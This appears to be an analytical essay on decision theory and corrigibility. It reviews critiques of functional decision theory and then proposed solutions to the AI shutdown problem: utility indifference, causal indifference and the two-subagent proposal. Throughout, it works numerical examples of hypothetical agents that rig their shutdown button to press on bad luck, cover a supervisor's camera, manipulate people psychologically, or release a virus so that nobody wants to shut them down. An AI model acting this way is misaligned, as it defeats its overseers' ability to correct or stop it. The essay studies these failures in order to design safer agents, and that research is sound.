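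Researchers sympathetic to FDT have made their own attempts, and Abram Demski described some of them in a reply to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. One uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. So far it has produced only a way for an agent to condition on its own output, which is closer to EDT. Another is modal updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT in which an agent derives the alternatives it considers from what it can prove. It is precise but a toy model. Demski also conceded that toy versions of FDT fail on some problems where the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor.

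Demski called the missing definition a serious problem, but argued that CDT faces it too, because physics is mathematics. He withdrew that argument after another commenter objected that physical systems have well-defined counterfactuals of their own. There is still no agreed definition. Kocurek thinks the problem can be solved, but leaves open how best to solve it. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, from June 2026, treats the problem as fatal.

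### Which function a physical process computes

An FDT agent also has to know which other systems compute the same function it does, and MacAskill argues that there is no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary calculator would not. For 6288 + 1048, it displays −7336. If the minus sign has its usual meaning there, the calculator adds the numbers and then negates the result. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the same function as an ordinary calculator in a different notation. MacAskill concludes that there are just two physical processes and various ways to interpret them. The same would be true of an agent and a predictor's simulation of it, so FDT's recommendation would depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

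The foreign calculator is a weak objection to FDT. On either interpretation, a different sum would change both displays, and anyone who knows the rule can work out one display from the other. Another reply to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a simulation that returns "deux boites" when the agent returns "two-box". The agent can still compare the outcome of that pair of outputs with the outcome of "one-box" and "une boite".

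MacAskill's other example is harder to answer. On most accounts of physical computation, a process computes a function if some mapping matches its physical states to the steps of the computation. So many mappings exist that part of the US economy might happen to compute the agent's function. The agent would then have to imagine that part of the economy changing with its choice. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must rule this out.

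One remedy would be to allow only mappings that the agent could use to predict the other system without already knowing its output. But usefulness in prediction is not enough. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* describes a variant of the smoking lesion problem in which an algorithm checks whether a person has the lesion and, if so, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her choice is good evidence about the algorithm's output, but refraining would not protect her, and FDT is supposed to recommend smoking. A definition of subjunctive dependence therefore has to distinguish an algorithm that models her reasoning from one that only correlates with her choice.

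Demski also replies that other questions depend on the same kind of fact. Whether an organism suffers may depend on which computation is running in it, and if so, there must be a fact about which computation that is. This argument will persuade only people who already hold a computational theory of mind.

### How similar a copy must be

Few pairs of systems are exact copies. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, two versions of a language model from Anthropic. Each model as a whole presumably computes a different function, though the two may handle a particular dilemma in the same way. According to the critique, there is no possible answer to whether one model's output would change if the other's did.

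A defender of FDT could look for a smaller function that both models compute. If each cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma because it works through the same short argument that mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection, they share that piece of reasoning despite their other differences. But if Opus 4.7 cooperates out of a trained habit of being agreeable, it would cooperate whatever the argument concluded, and a selfish Opus 4.6 following FDT should defect. Opus 4.7 cooperates in both cases, so someone who wants to know whether the models share a function has to find out how it reaches that decision.

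An agent that is unsure whether a near copy shares the relevant reasoning can use q, the probability that it does. At the stakes of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent should cooperate even if it thinks q is only 1 percent, but at stakes of $1 and $3 it should defect at that probability. This deals with ignorance about the other system, but it doesn't answer MacAskill's objection, because if there is no fact about whether two systems compute the same function, q isn't the probability of anything.

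MacAskill also objects that FDT's recommendations jump implausibly. He imagines a series of physical processes, each slightly more like a predictor than the last. Somewhere in the series, FDT switches from recommending two boxes to recommending one, although the physical difference is tiny. Replies to his critique point out that any theory that picks the best option has such switches. A traveller who prefers the cheaper of two hotels can switch her booking when one price moves by a cent. If q rises gradually along the series, the two options are worth almost the same where the recommendation changes, so an agent that is slightly wrong about q loses little. With an unmodified copy of a deterministic program running on the same input, q is close to 1.

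## Pressing the button on bad news: the outcome-pump problem

A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't stay balanced for long, which led Soares and colleagues to utility indifference. Their version recalculates the balance for every action the agent considers, so the agent won't give anything up merely to make a button press more or less likely. But it gives the agent a reason to arrange for the button to be pressed if the agent has bad luck, as if the arrangement made bad luck less likely.

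The name for this problem comes from Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which is about how hard it is to specify a wish. The essay imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. An owner who chooses heads and flips a coin sees heads. Someone uses the pump to move his mother away from the centre of a burning building, and the gas main explodes and throws her out. The pump also steers away from futures in which anyone presses its regret button, and a falling beam crushes the owner before he can reach it. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a website about AI alignment, applies the name to shutdown buttons. With the wrong correction, an agent plans as if its shutdown button could affect luck, which it cannot.

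### The correction terms

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it indifferent.

In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's utility is U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a1) if somebody does. The correction f depends on the agent's first action, a1:

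f(a1) = E(U_N | no press; a1) − E(U_S | press; a1)

The first term is a bonus equal to the utility the agent would expect from normal work if nobody pressed the button, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second is a penalty equal to the utility it expects under U_S after a press, which removes its reason to cause one.

Suppose a full night's work is worth 10 to the warehouse agent if it leaves the button alone. If the reward for shutting down is 20, the correction is 10 − 20 = −10, and if the reward is 0, the correction is 10. Shutting down is worth the reward plus the correction, which is 10 in both cases. Jamming the button or provoking the supervisor reduces the night's work by one unit, so either is worth 9 whether or not a press follows. The agent therefore leaves the button alone whatever the reward. If a faster conveyor doubles the value of the night's work, the correction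 rises with it.

The definition looks circular because the correction depends on what the agent will do later, which depends on a utility function that contains the correction. Soares and colleagues avoid this by making f depend only on the first action. After a press, f adds the same amount to the utility of every possible second action, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The agent therefore picks the action that maximises U_S, which is to shut down.

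Before the press, the agent has to compare its first actions. If nobody presses the button, a first action is worth E(U_N | no press; a1). If somebody does, it is worth

E(U_S | press; a1) + E(U_N | no press; a1) − E(U_S | press; a1),

in which the two U_S terms cancel. Both cases are then worth the same, so the probability of a press drops out:

E(U; a1) = E(U_N | no press; a1)

This is the core of Theorem 4, under which the agent always prefers the first action with the higher value on the right-hand side. By Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. If nobody does, the agent keeps acting like a U_N-maximiser.

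The agent reaches that certainty by conditioning on "no press", which also affects its other beliefs. An unpressed button can be evidence about other things, just as a low barometer reading is evidence about the weather.

### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues illustrate the problem using an agent whose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, whether or not the button is pressed. The agent can watch the coin, or it can first build a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails.

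If the agent watches, an unpressed button is no evidence of how the coin landed, so watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so building is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10, and the agent builds the arm.

The coin still lands tails half the time, and when it does, the arm presses the button and the agent shuts down. The agent can know all of this. After tails and a press, it gets U_S, minus the penalty that cancels U_S, plus a bonus of 10. The correction gives the agent the same utility as if the coin had landed heads, so correcting its beliefs about coins would not change its choice.

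Two further arms show where the gain comes from.

| Arrangement | Chance of a press | Chance of heads | Chance of heads given no press | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arm | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Arm that presses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Arm that presses on tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Arm that presses on heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The agent gains nothing from a random button press, only from one linked to tails. Theorem 4 doesn't rule out this gain, because the link raises the value of U_N given no press.

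The agent would also sacrifice utility to build the link. Suppose the arm lowers utility by 4 units however the coin lands. Building it is then worth 10 − 4 = 6 to the agent, still more than 5. But average U_N, not counting the correction, falls from 5 to 1.

Longer odds make the gamble worse. Suppose the warehouse agent could skip a night's work, worth 10, to enter a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of a prize worth 1,000. The ticket is worth 0.001 on average. If the agent also builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins, it values the plan at 1,000. On nearly every such night, it would sort no parcels and end up switched off. Soares and colleagues warn of agents that take wild gambles and cause their own shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

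The agent has to make such arrangements in advance, using a device, a helper or a binding commitment. Soares and colleagues note that in a model with more steps, the correction needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history. Once the coin has landed tails, the new bonus is 0, so the agent gains nothing by pressing the button. An agent that cannot reach its button might commit itself to acting destructively whenever it gets bad news, so that people press the button.

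### When people do the pressing

In the mirror case, an arm that presses the button on heads is already in place. If the agent leaves it there, an unpressed button means tails, which is worth 0. Without the arm, the coin is worth 5, so the agent would give up almost 5 to dismantle it. The agent then has a reason to prevent a press, and the correction was supposed to remove that reason.

Soares and colleagues think this incentive could be disastrous when people take the place of the arm. The programmers don't trust U_N, so an outcome that scores very high on U_N may alarm them. If they would then press the button, the agent has a reason to change them so that they wouldn't.

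Suppose that on one night in ten, a large delivery leads the warehouse agent to stack parcels across a fire exit, which raises the value of the night's work from 10 to 20. The supervisor sees this on camera and always presses the button. Conditional on no press, the night's work is worth 10. If the agent covers the camera, the night's work is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. The agent would therefore give up almost a full unit of work to cover the camera.

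The correction can also do harm when the agent doesn't tamper with anything. Suppose the conveyor can run slowly, which is safe and worth 8, or at full speed, which is worth 10 but has a 20 percent chance of causing an accident worth −100. A plain U_N-maximiser values full speed at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 and runs the conveyor slowly. Now add the correction and a supervisor who presses the button after every accident and at no other time. An unpressed button then means there was no accident, so the agent ignores the accident penalty, values full speed at 10 and chooses it.

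A less attentive supervisor would make this agent more careful. If she presses the button after only half of the accidents, full speed is worth (0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 100)/0.9, or about −2.2, and the agent slows down. This seems more worrying than the arm, because people usually press a shutdown button when something has gone wrong.

### Why a different decision theory doesn't help

Soares and colleagues find the agent's behaviour reminiscent of EDT, which David Lewis criticised as "an irrational policy of managing the news". Giving the agent CDT or FDT instead doesn't stop it from building the arm, though it does help in XOR blackmail, where CDT and FDT homeowners refuse to pay.

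A decision theory determines which probabilities the agent assigns to the outcomes of each act. If the agent builds the arm, all three theories assign a 50 percent chance to heads with no press and a 50 percent chance to tails with a press. Under CDT, building the arm causes a press on tails and has no effect on the coin. Under FDT, the coin doesn't depend on the output of the agent's decision function either. If the agent has copies with coins of their own, they build arms too, but the agent's own coin stays fair. Under EDT, building the arm is no evidence about how the coin will land.

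The agent then multiplies these probabilities by its utilities. Heads is worth 10, and tails with a press is also worth 10 on average because of the correction. Building the arm is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 under all three theories, compared with 5 for watching.

The conditioning that causes the trouble is inside the utility function, which every decision theory takes as given. The formulas for EDT, CDT and FDT differ in what follows the conditioning bar, but all three use the same V, the utility of the outcome, and here V contains the correction. The algebra behind Theorem 4 holds for any probabilities of an act's outcomes, as long as the correction uses the same ones. The theories may disagree about those probabilities, for example when someone predicts the agent's choice, but under each theory the agent still maximises U_N given an unpressed button.

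Conversely, an EDT agent that maximises plain U_N, without the correction, has no reason to build the arm, because building it is worth 5, the same as watching. The comparison with EDT therefore describes the fault well but is misleading about how to fix it. An EDT agent conditions on its own act, while utility indifference conditions on the state of the button, so the correction itself has to change.

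Soares and colleagues suggest a form of counterfactual reasoning that would remove the gain from the arm, because the coin stays fair if the agent supposes that someone holds the button off. Carey and Everitt (2023) describe a later design of this kind, causal indifference, in *Human Control*.

### Other versions of the correction

The outcome-pump problem doesn't depend on the exact formula. Arbital describes an agent that gives U_N a fixed weight of 0.75 and U_S a weight of 0.25, however likely a press is. The agent calculates the U_N part conditional on no press and the U_S part conditional on a press. Suppose an asteroid has a 99 percent chance of hitting the Earth, and U_N is 100 if it misses and 0 if it hits. If the button press is unrelated to the asteroid, the U_N part contributes 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. If the agent commits to pressing the button exactly when the asteroid hits, the U_N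 part contributes 0.75 × 100 = 75. The agent acts as if its commitment had cut the chance of a strike to 25 percent.

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a rule under which the assumed probability of a press must match the probability that results from the agent's plan. Arbital first describes a simple version that still uses conditioning, and shows that it can leave the agent switching endlessly between plans. If the agent assumes a 10 percent chance of a press, pressing exactly when the asteroid hits seems to reduce the chance of a strike to 10 percent. But under that plan the real chance of a press is 99 percent. If the agent assumes 99 percent instead, pressing exactly when the asteroid misses looks better, because it seems to reduce the chance of a strike to 1 percent. The real chance of a press is then 1 percent, and the first plan looks better again. Similarly, when the woman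 in Death in Damascus leans towards either city, she has a reason to prefer the other. Olah and Taylor's actual proposal replaced the conditioning with an intervention.

Armstrong's own version has a different weakness. It ties the correction to a rare random event, such as a fault in the button's wire that blocks one signal in a million. The agent then plans as if the signal would fail after any press. As long as the agent cannot influence the fault, it gains nothing from the arm, because the fault is unrelated to the coin. But the agent would bet heavily that the next signal will fail, and almost always lose. Soares and colleagues object to this version because it makes an agent act on incorrect beliefs and accept bad gambles.

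*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) points out that the correction doesn't cancel any incentive to press or disable the button that the normal reward function already contains. In its example, an agent that makes cars prefers to press or disable the button if doing so yields more cars. The paper's practical remedy is to build the agent and the button so that either act would use up substantial resources. That works if the agent has only a little to gain. It would not stop the coin agent unless the agent lost at least 5 by using the arm, or the lottery agent unless it lost at least 990 by using its device. It also doesn't help with the conveyor, where the supervisor presses the button and the agent uses up no resources.

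### Whether an agent may cause its own shutdown

An agent that builds the arm violates the third requirement on Soares and colleagues' list, which is that it should have no reason to get its button pressed. Thorstad drops that requirement. In his version, an agent should shut down on request in specified circumstances, not try to prevent such requests in those circumstances, and otherwise pursue its goals competently.

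The arm that presses on tails is consistent with the first two of these conditions, since the agent shuts down and prevents nothing. Whether the agent is competent depends on how much the arm reduces U_N. If the arm doesn't reduce it, the average value of U_N is 5 with or without the arm, so the original example need not count as a failure on Thorstad's version. If the arm reduces U_N by 4, the agent loses four fifths of the value it could have had. The lottery and the conveyor are also clear cases of incompetence.

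Covering the camera violates the ban on preventing requests, at least if the specified circumstances include blocked fire exits. For arguments about existential risk, Thorstad narrows the circumstances to those where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, which excludes coins and fire exits. But if U_N rated such a catastrophe as very good news, and people would press the button when they foresaw it, the agent would have the same reason to stop them. Utility indifference therefore fails on Thorstad's version too, even though a free arm is acceptable.

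In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) doubts that shutdown-seeking agents would be very useful, though he refers readers to Goldstein and Robinson for another view. The coin agent differs from these agents because it would give up nothing for a random press.

Thorstad dropped the requirement so that an agent about to cause a catastrophe could encourage its own shutdown. This reason doesn't apply to the arm, because a coin landing tails isn't a sign of danger. Dropping the requirement altogether also permits too much. An agent might commit to smashing equipment on tails so that people press the button, and it could still meet all three conditions if its goals give no weight to the equipment. A narrower exception would be enough for Thorstad's purpose. It would let the agent warn people of a danger it has noticed and ask them to shut it down, but not make a press depend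 on anything else.

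## Planning as if the button were set from outside

Utility indifference goes wrong because the agent treats an unpressed button as evidence about coins, deliveries and accidents. The agent would avoid this if it planned as if someone had set the button from outside, because the button's state would then not be evidence about anything else. This kind of planning is a single-button intervention, since the agent imagines only one physical button being set.

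In the warehouse, running the conveyor at full speed looked worth 10 because an unpressed button meant there had been no accident. If the agent instead supposes that the button stays unpressed whatever happens, it still counts possible accidents. Full speed is then worth −12, as it is to a plain U_N-maximiser, and the agent chooses the slow setting, worth 8. It also has no reason to cover the supervisor's camera, because the night's work is worth 11 whether or not the camera is covered.

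An agent that always supposed the button was unpressed would have no reason to prepare for shutdown. Designs of this kind therefore also have the agent suppose that the button is pressed, and they differ in how they combine the two suppositions.

### Compensation for the other outcome

Soares proposed one such design after *Corrigibility* appeared. The agent's utility is:

- U_N + E(U_S | do(press)) if nobody presses the button
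- U_S + E(U_N | do(no press)) if somebody does

Whether or not the button is pressed, the agent receives its utility under one function plus the utility it would have expected under the other if the button had been in the opposite state. After a press, the second term doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so the agent maximises U_S and shuts down. If the causes of a press are unrelated to the agent's utility, the expected total is the same in both cases, and the agent gains nothing by changing the chance of a press.

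The coin-and-arm case is a harder test because the press depends on something the agent values. U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails, and U_S can be 0 throughout. Watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent builds the arm that presses the button on tails, it gets 10 on heads with no press, and on tails the button is pressed and the agent gets the compensation E(U_N | do(no press)).

This compensation depends on whether the agent holds the coin's actual result fixed. If it does, the coin is still tails when the button stays up, so the compensation is 0 and the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it instead averages over both results, the compensation is 5 and the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5.

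Soares spelled out the calculation when a commenter raised a related case. The agent takes its model of the world from before it observed anything, overwrites the button's state, and averages over whatever else it might have observed. This is the averaging version, so the agent would give up as much as 2.5 units to build the arm. But Soares said he wanted an agent that plans as if the chance of a press were fixed and independent of what the programmers do. With the coin and the arm, only the other version achieves that, so the averaging looks like one of the hidden faults Soares warned his version might have. An earlier formula in the same exchange, which Soares was trying to simplify, used the actual observation.

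### A die that overrides the button

Jessica Taylor's version needs no compensation. It adds a three-sided die and a hidden mechanism that the die controls. With a small probability ε, the mechanism stops the button from going down, and with the same probability, it pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works as usual. The agent can see the button but not the die. The designer chooses a number q between 0 and 1, and the agent's utility is q × U_N if the mechanism blocks the button, (1 − q) × U_S if the mechanism forces it down, and 0 otherwise.

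The agent's choices affect its utility only in the two rare cases, so it plans for those. In both, pushing or guarding the button makes no difference, so the agent has no reason to do either. If it later sees the button up, it can rule out a forced press, so it maximises U_N. If it sees the button down, it can rule out a blocked press, so it maximises U_S and shuts down. The arm doesn't help the agent, because the die is independent of the coin. When the mechanism blocks the button, U_N averages 5 with or without an arm.

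Taylor expected such an agent to gather resources before the moment when someone might press the button, and to put off important decisions until afterwards. Armstrong describes a similar rare event in *translation counterfactual* and contrasts it with treating the chance of a press as fixed.

Carey and Everitt turn Taylor's idea into an algorithm, causal indifference, which maximises E(U_N | do(no request)) + E(U_S | do(request)). It intervenes on the person's request for shutdown instead of on the button. They prove that the agent obeys and stays under control, but they have to assume that an agent with no interest in changing the request will leave the person able to recognise danger. Causal indifference gives the agent no reason to deceive or inform the person, because each term fixes the request regardless of what she knows.

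In Taylor's design, q does the work of a probability that nobody presses the button, though it need not match the real one. Olah and Taylor's rule makes the two match, and *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* illustrates it with an AI that has four options:

| Action | Is the button pressed? | Utility if the button is up | Utility if the button is down |
|---|---|---|---|
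| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes, by people | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action is stable under this rule. If the AI makes 10 paperclips, people press the button, and with the button pressed it would have done better to shut down. If it shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and with the button not pressed it would have done better to make paperclips. The only stable plan is to choose between these two actions at random with equal probability. People then press the button with probability one half, and each action is worth 5. Destroying the button is worth only 4.5, so the AI leaves it alone.

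This is an odd way to be safe, because the AI switches itself off half the time without being asked. It also scores 0 whichever action it takes, because the button is always in the wrong state for that action. A fixed weight works better here. If the AI always gives the unpressed button a weight of 0.75, making 10 paperclips is worth 7.5, destroying the button 6.75 and shutting down at once 2.5. In a ten-step version of the game, some of the best plans under Olah and Taylor's rule have the AI keep making paperclips after the button is pressed. Taylor looked for a stable rule that would prevent this but did not find one.

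### Two subagents and a bet

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), a forum post co-written by John Wentworth, divides the agent into two subagents. The normal-work subagent maximises E(U_N | do(no press)), and the shutdown subagent maximises E(U_S | do(press)). Either can veto an action, in which case the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing. The subagents can also negotiate and make binding contracts.

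As in Soares and colleagues' model, the agent acts once before the button's state is settled and once after. Before the first action, the subagents make a bet. The normal-work subagent promises to follow the shutdown subagent's preferences if the button goes down, and the shutdown subagent promises the reverse if it stays up. The normal-work subagent plans as if the button will certainly stay up, and the shutdown subagent plans as if it will certainly go down, so each thinks it gives up nothing by making its promise. Once the button's state is known, one subagent has full control. The agent therefore shuts down after a press and otherwise carries on with its work.

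The normal-work subagent supposes that the button would stay up even if the arm pushed it. The coin is still fair under this supposition, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. The shutdown subagent supposes that the button goes down with or without an arm, so it gains nothing from building one either. If the arm lowered U_N by 4, building it would be worth only 1 to the normal-work subagent, which would veto it if the default were to watch.

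The subagents' influence corresponds to Taylor's q. Wentworth suggests that the two subagents together may behave like a single agent whose estimate of the probability that the button is pressed depends mostly on their relative bargaining power rather than on the evidence.

### An example with three scenarios

A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* argued that the two subagents would still agree to manipulate the button. The commenter considered three equally likely scenarios. Someone presses the button in scenario A, nobody presses it in scenario B, and the AI gains control of it in scenario C. Both subagents get 0 in A and B. In C, the normal-work subagent gets 6 and the shutdown subagent gets −6. The subagents have to agree in advance whether the AI will press the button in C.

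Suppose first that the subagents condition on the button's state. If the AI will press in C, the normal-work subagent averages over B alone and expects 0, while the shutdown subagent averages over A and C and expects (0 − 6)/2 = −3. If the AI will not press in C, the normal-work subagent averages over B and C and expects (0 + 6)/2 = 3, while the shutdown subagent averages over A alone and expects 0. Each subagent expects 3 units more if the AI doesn't press, so both prefer that. Their expectations rise only because leaving the button up in C moves a good scenario into the normal-work subagent's average and a bad one out of the shutdown subagent's, without improving any scenario.

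If the subagents intervene, both keep all three scenarios. The normal-work subagent supposes the button is up in all three and expects (0 + 0 + 6)/3 = 2 under either plan. The shutdown subagent supposes the button is down in all three and expects −2 under either plan.

| | AI presses in C | AI doesn't press in C |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-work subagent, conditioning | 0 | 3 |
| Shutdown subagent, conditioning | −3 | 0 |
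| Normal-work subagent, intervening | 2 | 2 |
| Shutdown subagent, intervening | −2 | −2 |

Wentworth replied that neither subagent sees any way to control the button, because nothing in the model it plans with affects the button. The commenter agreed that the argument had relied on ordinary conditioning. Even so, the proposal expresses less confidence that the agent won't manipulate the button than it does in its other claims, because bets with outsiders might give the agent a reason to do so.

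### Bets on the button

An agent that plans by intervention loses bets to anyone who knows that the button usually goes down when people push it. Suppose the warehouse supervisor pushes the button on half of all nights, and it goes down every time she does. A dealer offers a ticket that pays 1 unit of U_N if she pushes the button and it stays up, so the ticket never pays. But the normal-work subagent assumes that the button stays up whatever she does, so it values the ticket at 0.5 and wants to buy one every night at a price of 0.4. The shutdown subagent objects only if U_S gives some weight to the loss. Taylor pointed out the same weakness in her own design.

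Soares's design has this problem too. Suppose someone is certain to press the button, and a stranger asks the agent for 1 unit of U_N now and promises 2 units back if the button stays up. The compensation term covers the imagined case in which the button stays up, so the agent can count a profit of 1 even though it will lose 1. Soares agreed that this offer would work on his agent if the payment depended on the exact variable in the formula. The only repair he could think of was to stop that variable from affecting anything else in the agent's model, which he considered difficult and inelegant.

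A commenter raised the betting problem for the two subagents as well. Someone who replied didn't regard it as fatal, since a corrigible agent will probably be inefficient in some ways, but had no argument that it must be inefficient in this one. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* comes close to supplying one. The proof concerns two conditions on an agent that should be indifferent to some event:

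- Sane pure bets: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.
- Weak indifference: if one action is better than another when the event happens and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers it, even if the two actions make the event more or less likely.

In the proof's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should not care who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier talks kings into surrendering, so whichever country he visits wins with probability 0.1. He also charges a fee of 0.1 for carrying a bet against the country he visits. The table's last column gives each action's value to an agent that supposes each country's victory in turn and weights the two equally.

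| Courier visits | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | True expected utility | Value with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If the courier goes to Northland, sane pure bets requires the agent to bet on Southland, because 0.8 is more than 0.1. But weak indifference requires it to prefer sending him to Southland with the same bet, which saves the fee whoever wins. Once he is going to Southland, sane pure bets requires a bet on Northland, and weak indifference then requires the agent to prefer sending him to Northland with that bet. These preferences form a cycle, so no agent with consistent preferences meets both conditions.

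The proof uses conditional expectations, but in this example an intervention on the winner gives the same numbers, because the payoff depends only on the agent's action and on who wins. The agent with equal weights satisfies weak indifference here, so it bets on whichever country the courier visits and expects 0.1 when it could have had 0.8. The proof shows that an agent that will never give up any payoff to change the chance of a press has to turn down some good bets, but it doesn't show that every loss like this one is necessary. The practical lesson is to look for designs whose losses stay within known limits.

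A commenter on the proof rejects the demand for sane pure bets. The commenter's example is an AI whose task is to raise human intelligence with nanomedicine. It can run careful studies, or it can release a virus that raises intelligence sooner and also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. The chance of a press is close to zero either way, so sane pure bets favours the virus. The commenter proposes adding E(U_N | do(no press)) and E(U_S | do(press)) in fixed proportions, much as Carey and Everitt do. This wouldn't obviously help, because an intervention removes only the gains that come through the button, and the virus still raises intelligence sooner when the agent supposes that the button isn't pressed.

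The person who replied to the commenter about the two subagents' bets also suggested adding a third subagent as a remedy. It wouldn't care what the agent does and would only try to make money on the agent's internal bets, using accurate probabilities. Suppose the two original subagents have equal influence, so their bet gives even odds on a press, but people actually press the button on one night in a hundred. The third subagent can bet against a press at even odds and win 99 times in 100, which would push the internal odds towards the true ones.

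The person who suggested the trader had no argument either way about whether it would lead the agent to influence the button. It might, because the trader profits if nobody presses the button, and its model includes the fact that covering the camera makes a press less likely. The other two subagents plan as if the cover had no effect on the button, so they would agree to it for any payment that exceeded its cost to them. Designers could forbid the trader to pay for actions, but an outsider who had bet against a press could still make the same offer. This weakness seems more serious than losing money on tickets, because it leads the agent to tamper with its own supervision.

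### When people have a backup

Taylor's other objection is that people who try to press the button and find that it doesn't work would turn to other means, such as bombs. Her agent gives weight to U_N only when the mechanism blocks the button, and in some of those cases people have already tried to press it. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent this, for example by manipulating people psychologically.

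The same thing can happen in the warehouse. Suppose the supervisor would see parcels across the fire exit on one night in ten, and that if the button then fails, she pulls the plug, which cuts the value of that night's work from 20 to 5. An agent that supposes the button is unpressed then values an uncovered camera at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 and a covered one at 11. It would give up to 1.5 units to cover the camera, whereas the agent with utility indifference would have given up less than 1. The intervention was meant to remove the gain from covering the camera, but the agent still gains because covering it keeps the supervisor from pulling the plug.

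In *all the indifference designs*, Armstrong accepts a similar criticism of the rare event he uses, a fault that blocks the button's signal. The designer wants the agent to consider what would happen if people chose not to press the button, but the fault makes it consider what would happen if they pressed it and nothing changed. People may behave very differently in those two cases.

Taylor considered telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but thought this brittle and unrealistic. It would also mean giving up the backup when it is needed. Carey and Everitt's choice to intervene on the request is a better reply. If the agent supposes that the supervisor never asks for shutdown, it doesn't have to imagine a failed press, so a plug that she pulls only after a failed press doesn't affect its calculation. But she has still seen the blocked exit, and if she might pull the plug as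 soon as she sees it, without trying the button first, the agent still gains by covering the camera.

### Whether the design needs false beliefs

Commenters on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* also objected that each subagent has to be badly mistaken about how likely the button is to be pressed. One argued that this breaks the terms of the shutdown problem, because an agent that acts on false beliefs does its normal work worse. Soares and colleagues had tried to get the right behaviour from the utility function while leaving the agent's beliefs accurate. Another commenter thought it might be hard to keep the subagents so mistaken, and that the mistake might spread to their other beliefs.

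Wentworth agreed that the mistake was a drawback. A third commenter asked how a subagent could keep operating in a world that contradicts its assumptions. Wentworth replied that CDT agents are strange in the same way. They alter their model of the world as part of how they plan. For example, a CDT player in Newcomb's problem cuts the link between her predisposition and her choice when she compares her options, but she doesn't believe that her choice has no causes.

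The comparison is fair as far as belief goes, but a CDT player who supposes that she takes both boxes can make that true by taking them. The normal-work subagent supposes that the button stays up but cannot keep it up, so its plan may have to work in a world where the button goes down.

Taylor's design shows that an agent can make these bad bets without the false belief. Her agent knows exactly how rarely the mechanism interferes, but its utility function counts only the cases where it does. It would still pay 0.4 for the dealer's worthless ticket, because the ticket pays out in half of the cases that count for U_N. The argument is therefore stronger as an objection to the agent's behavior than to its beliefs.

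False beliefs could still do damage if engineers built them in literally. Arbital reports a suspicion that an agent using Olah and Taylor's rule might misbehave because it gives the actual world a probability at or near zero. Suppose the normal-work subagent is certain that the button cannot go down, and then the supervisor pushes it and it does. The subagent might conclude that its sensor is faulty and refuse to hand over control, even though the bet requires the handover. A subagent that uses the supposition only for planning can record the press like any other event. The problem doesn't arise in Taylor's design, because the agent expects to see an ordinary press most of the time when someone pushes the button.

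### Vetoes and long-term investment

The shutdown subagent's veto might also stop the agent from investing in anything. In one commenter's example, the default action yields a utility of 0 at every step, while investing yields −1 at the first step and 10 at every step after that. People would want the agent to invest if an early shutdown is unlikely. But the shutdown subagent plans as if the button will be pressed before the second step, so it compares −1 followed by shutdown with 0 followed by shutdown, and vetoes the investment.

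Wentworth replied that these numbers are values of U_N, whereas the shutdown subagent maximises U_S, which may rank the two actions quite differently. This answers the example as stated. If the warehouse agent spends an hour repairing the conveyor, it sorts fewer parcels that night, but this need not lower U_S, which concerns safe shutdown. The objection still applies when an investment makes shutdown harder. A half-built extension to the warehouse might take days to make safe, so a well-designed U_S would give starting it a lower value. The veto would then block some worthwhile projects, though these are also the ones people would most want an agent to reconsider.

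Choosing the default action is also difficult. Doing nothing is an obvious choice because it is unlikely to be disastrous, but if it is also the best possible outcome under U_S, the shutdown subagent can get that outcome by vetoing everything else. The proposal therefore needs a U_S under which some other action is better than doing nothing, and it gives no example. Its designers would also like the normal-work subagent to have most of the bargaining power. A commenter pointed out that this is hard to combine with a true veto, because the shutdown subagent can threaten to block every action until it gets a larger share.

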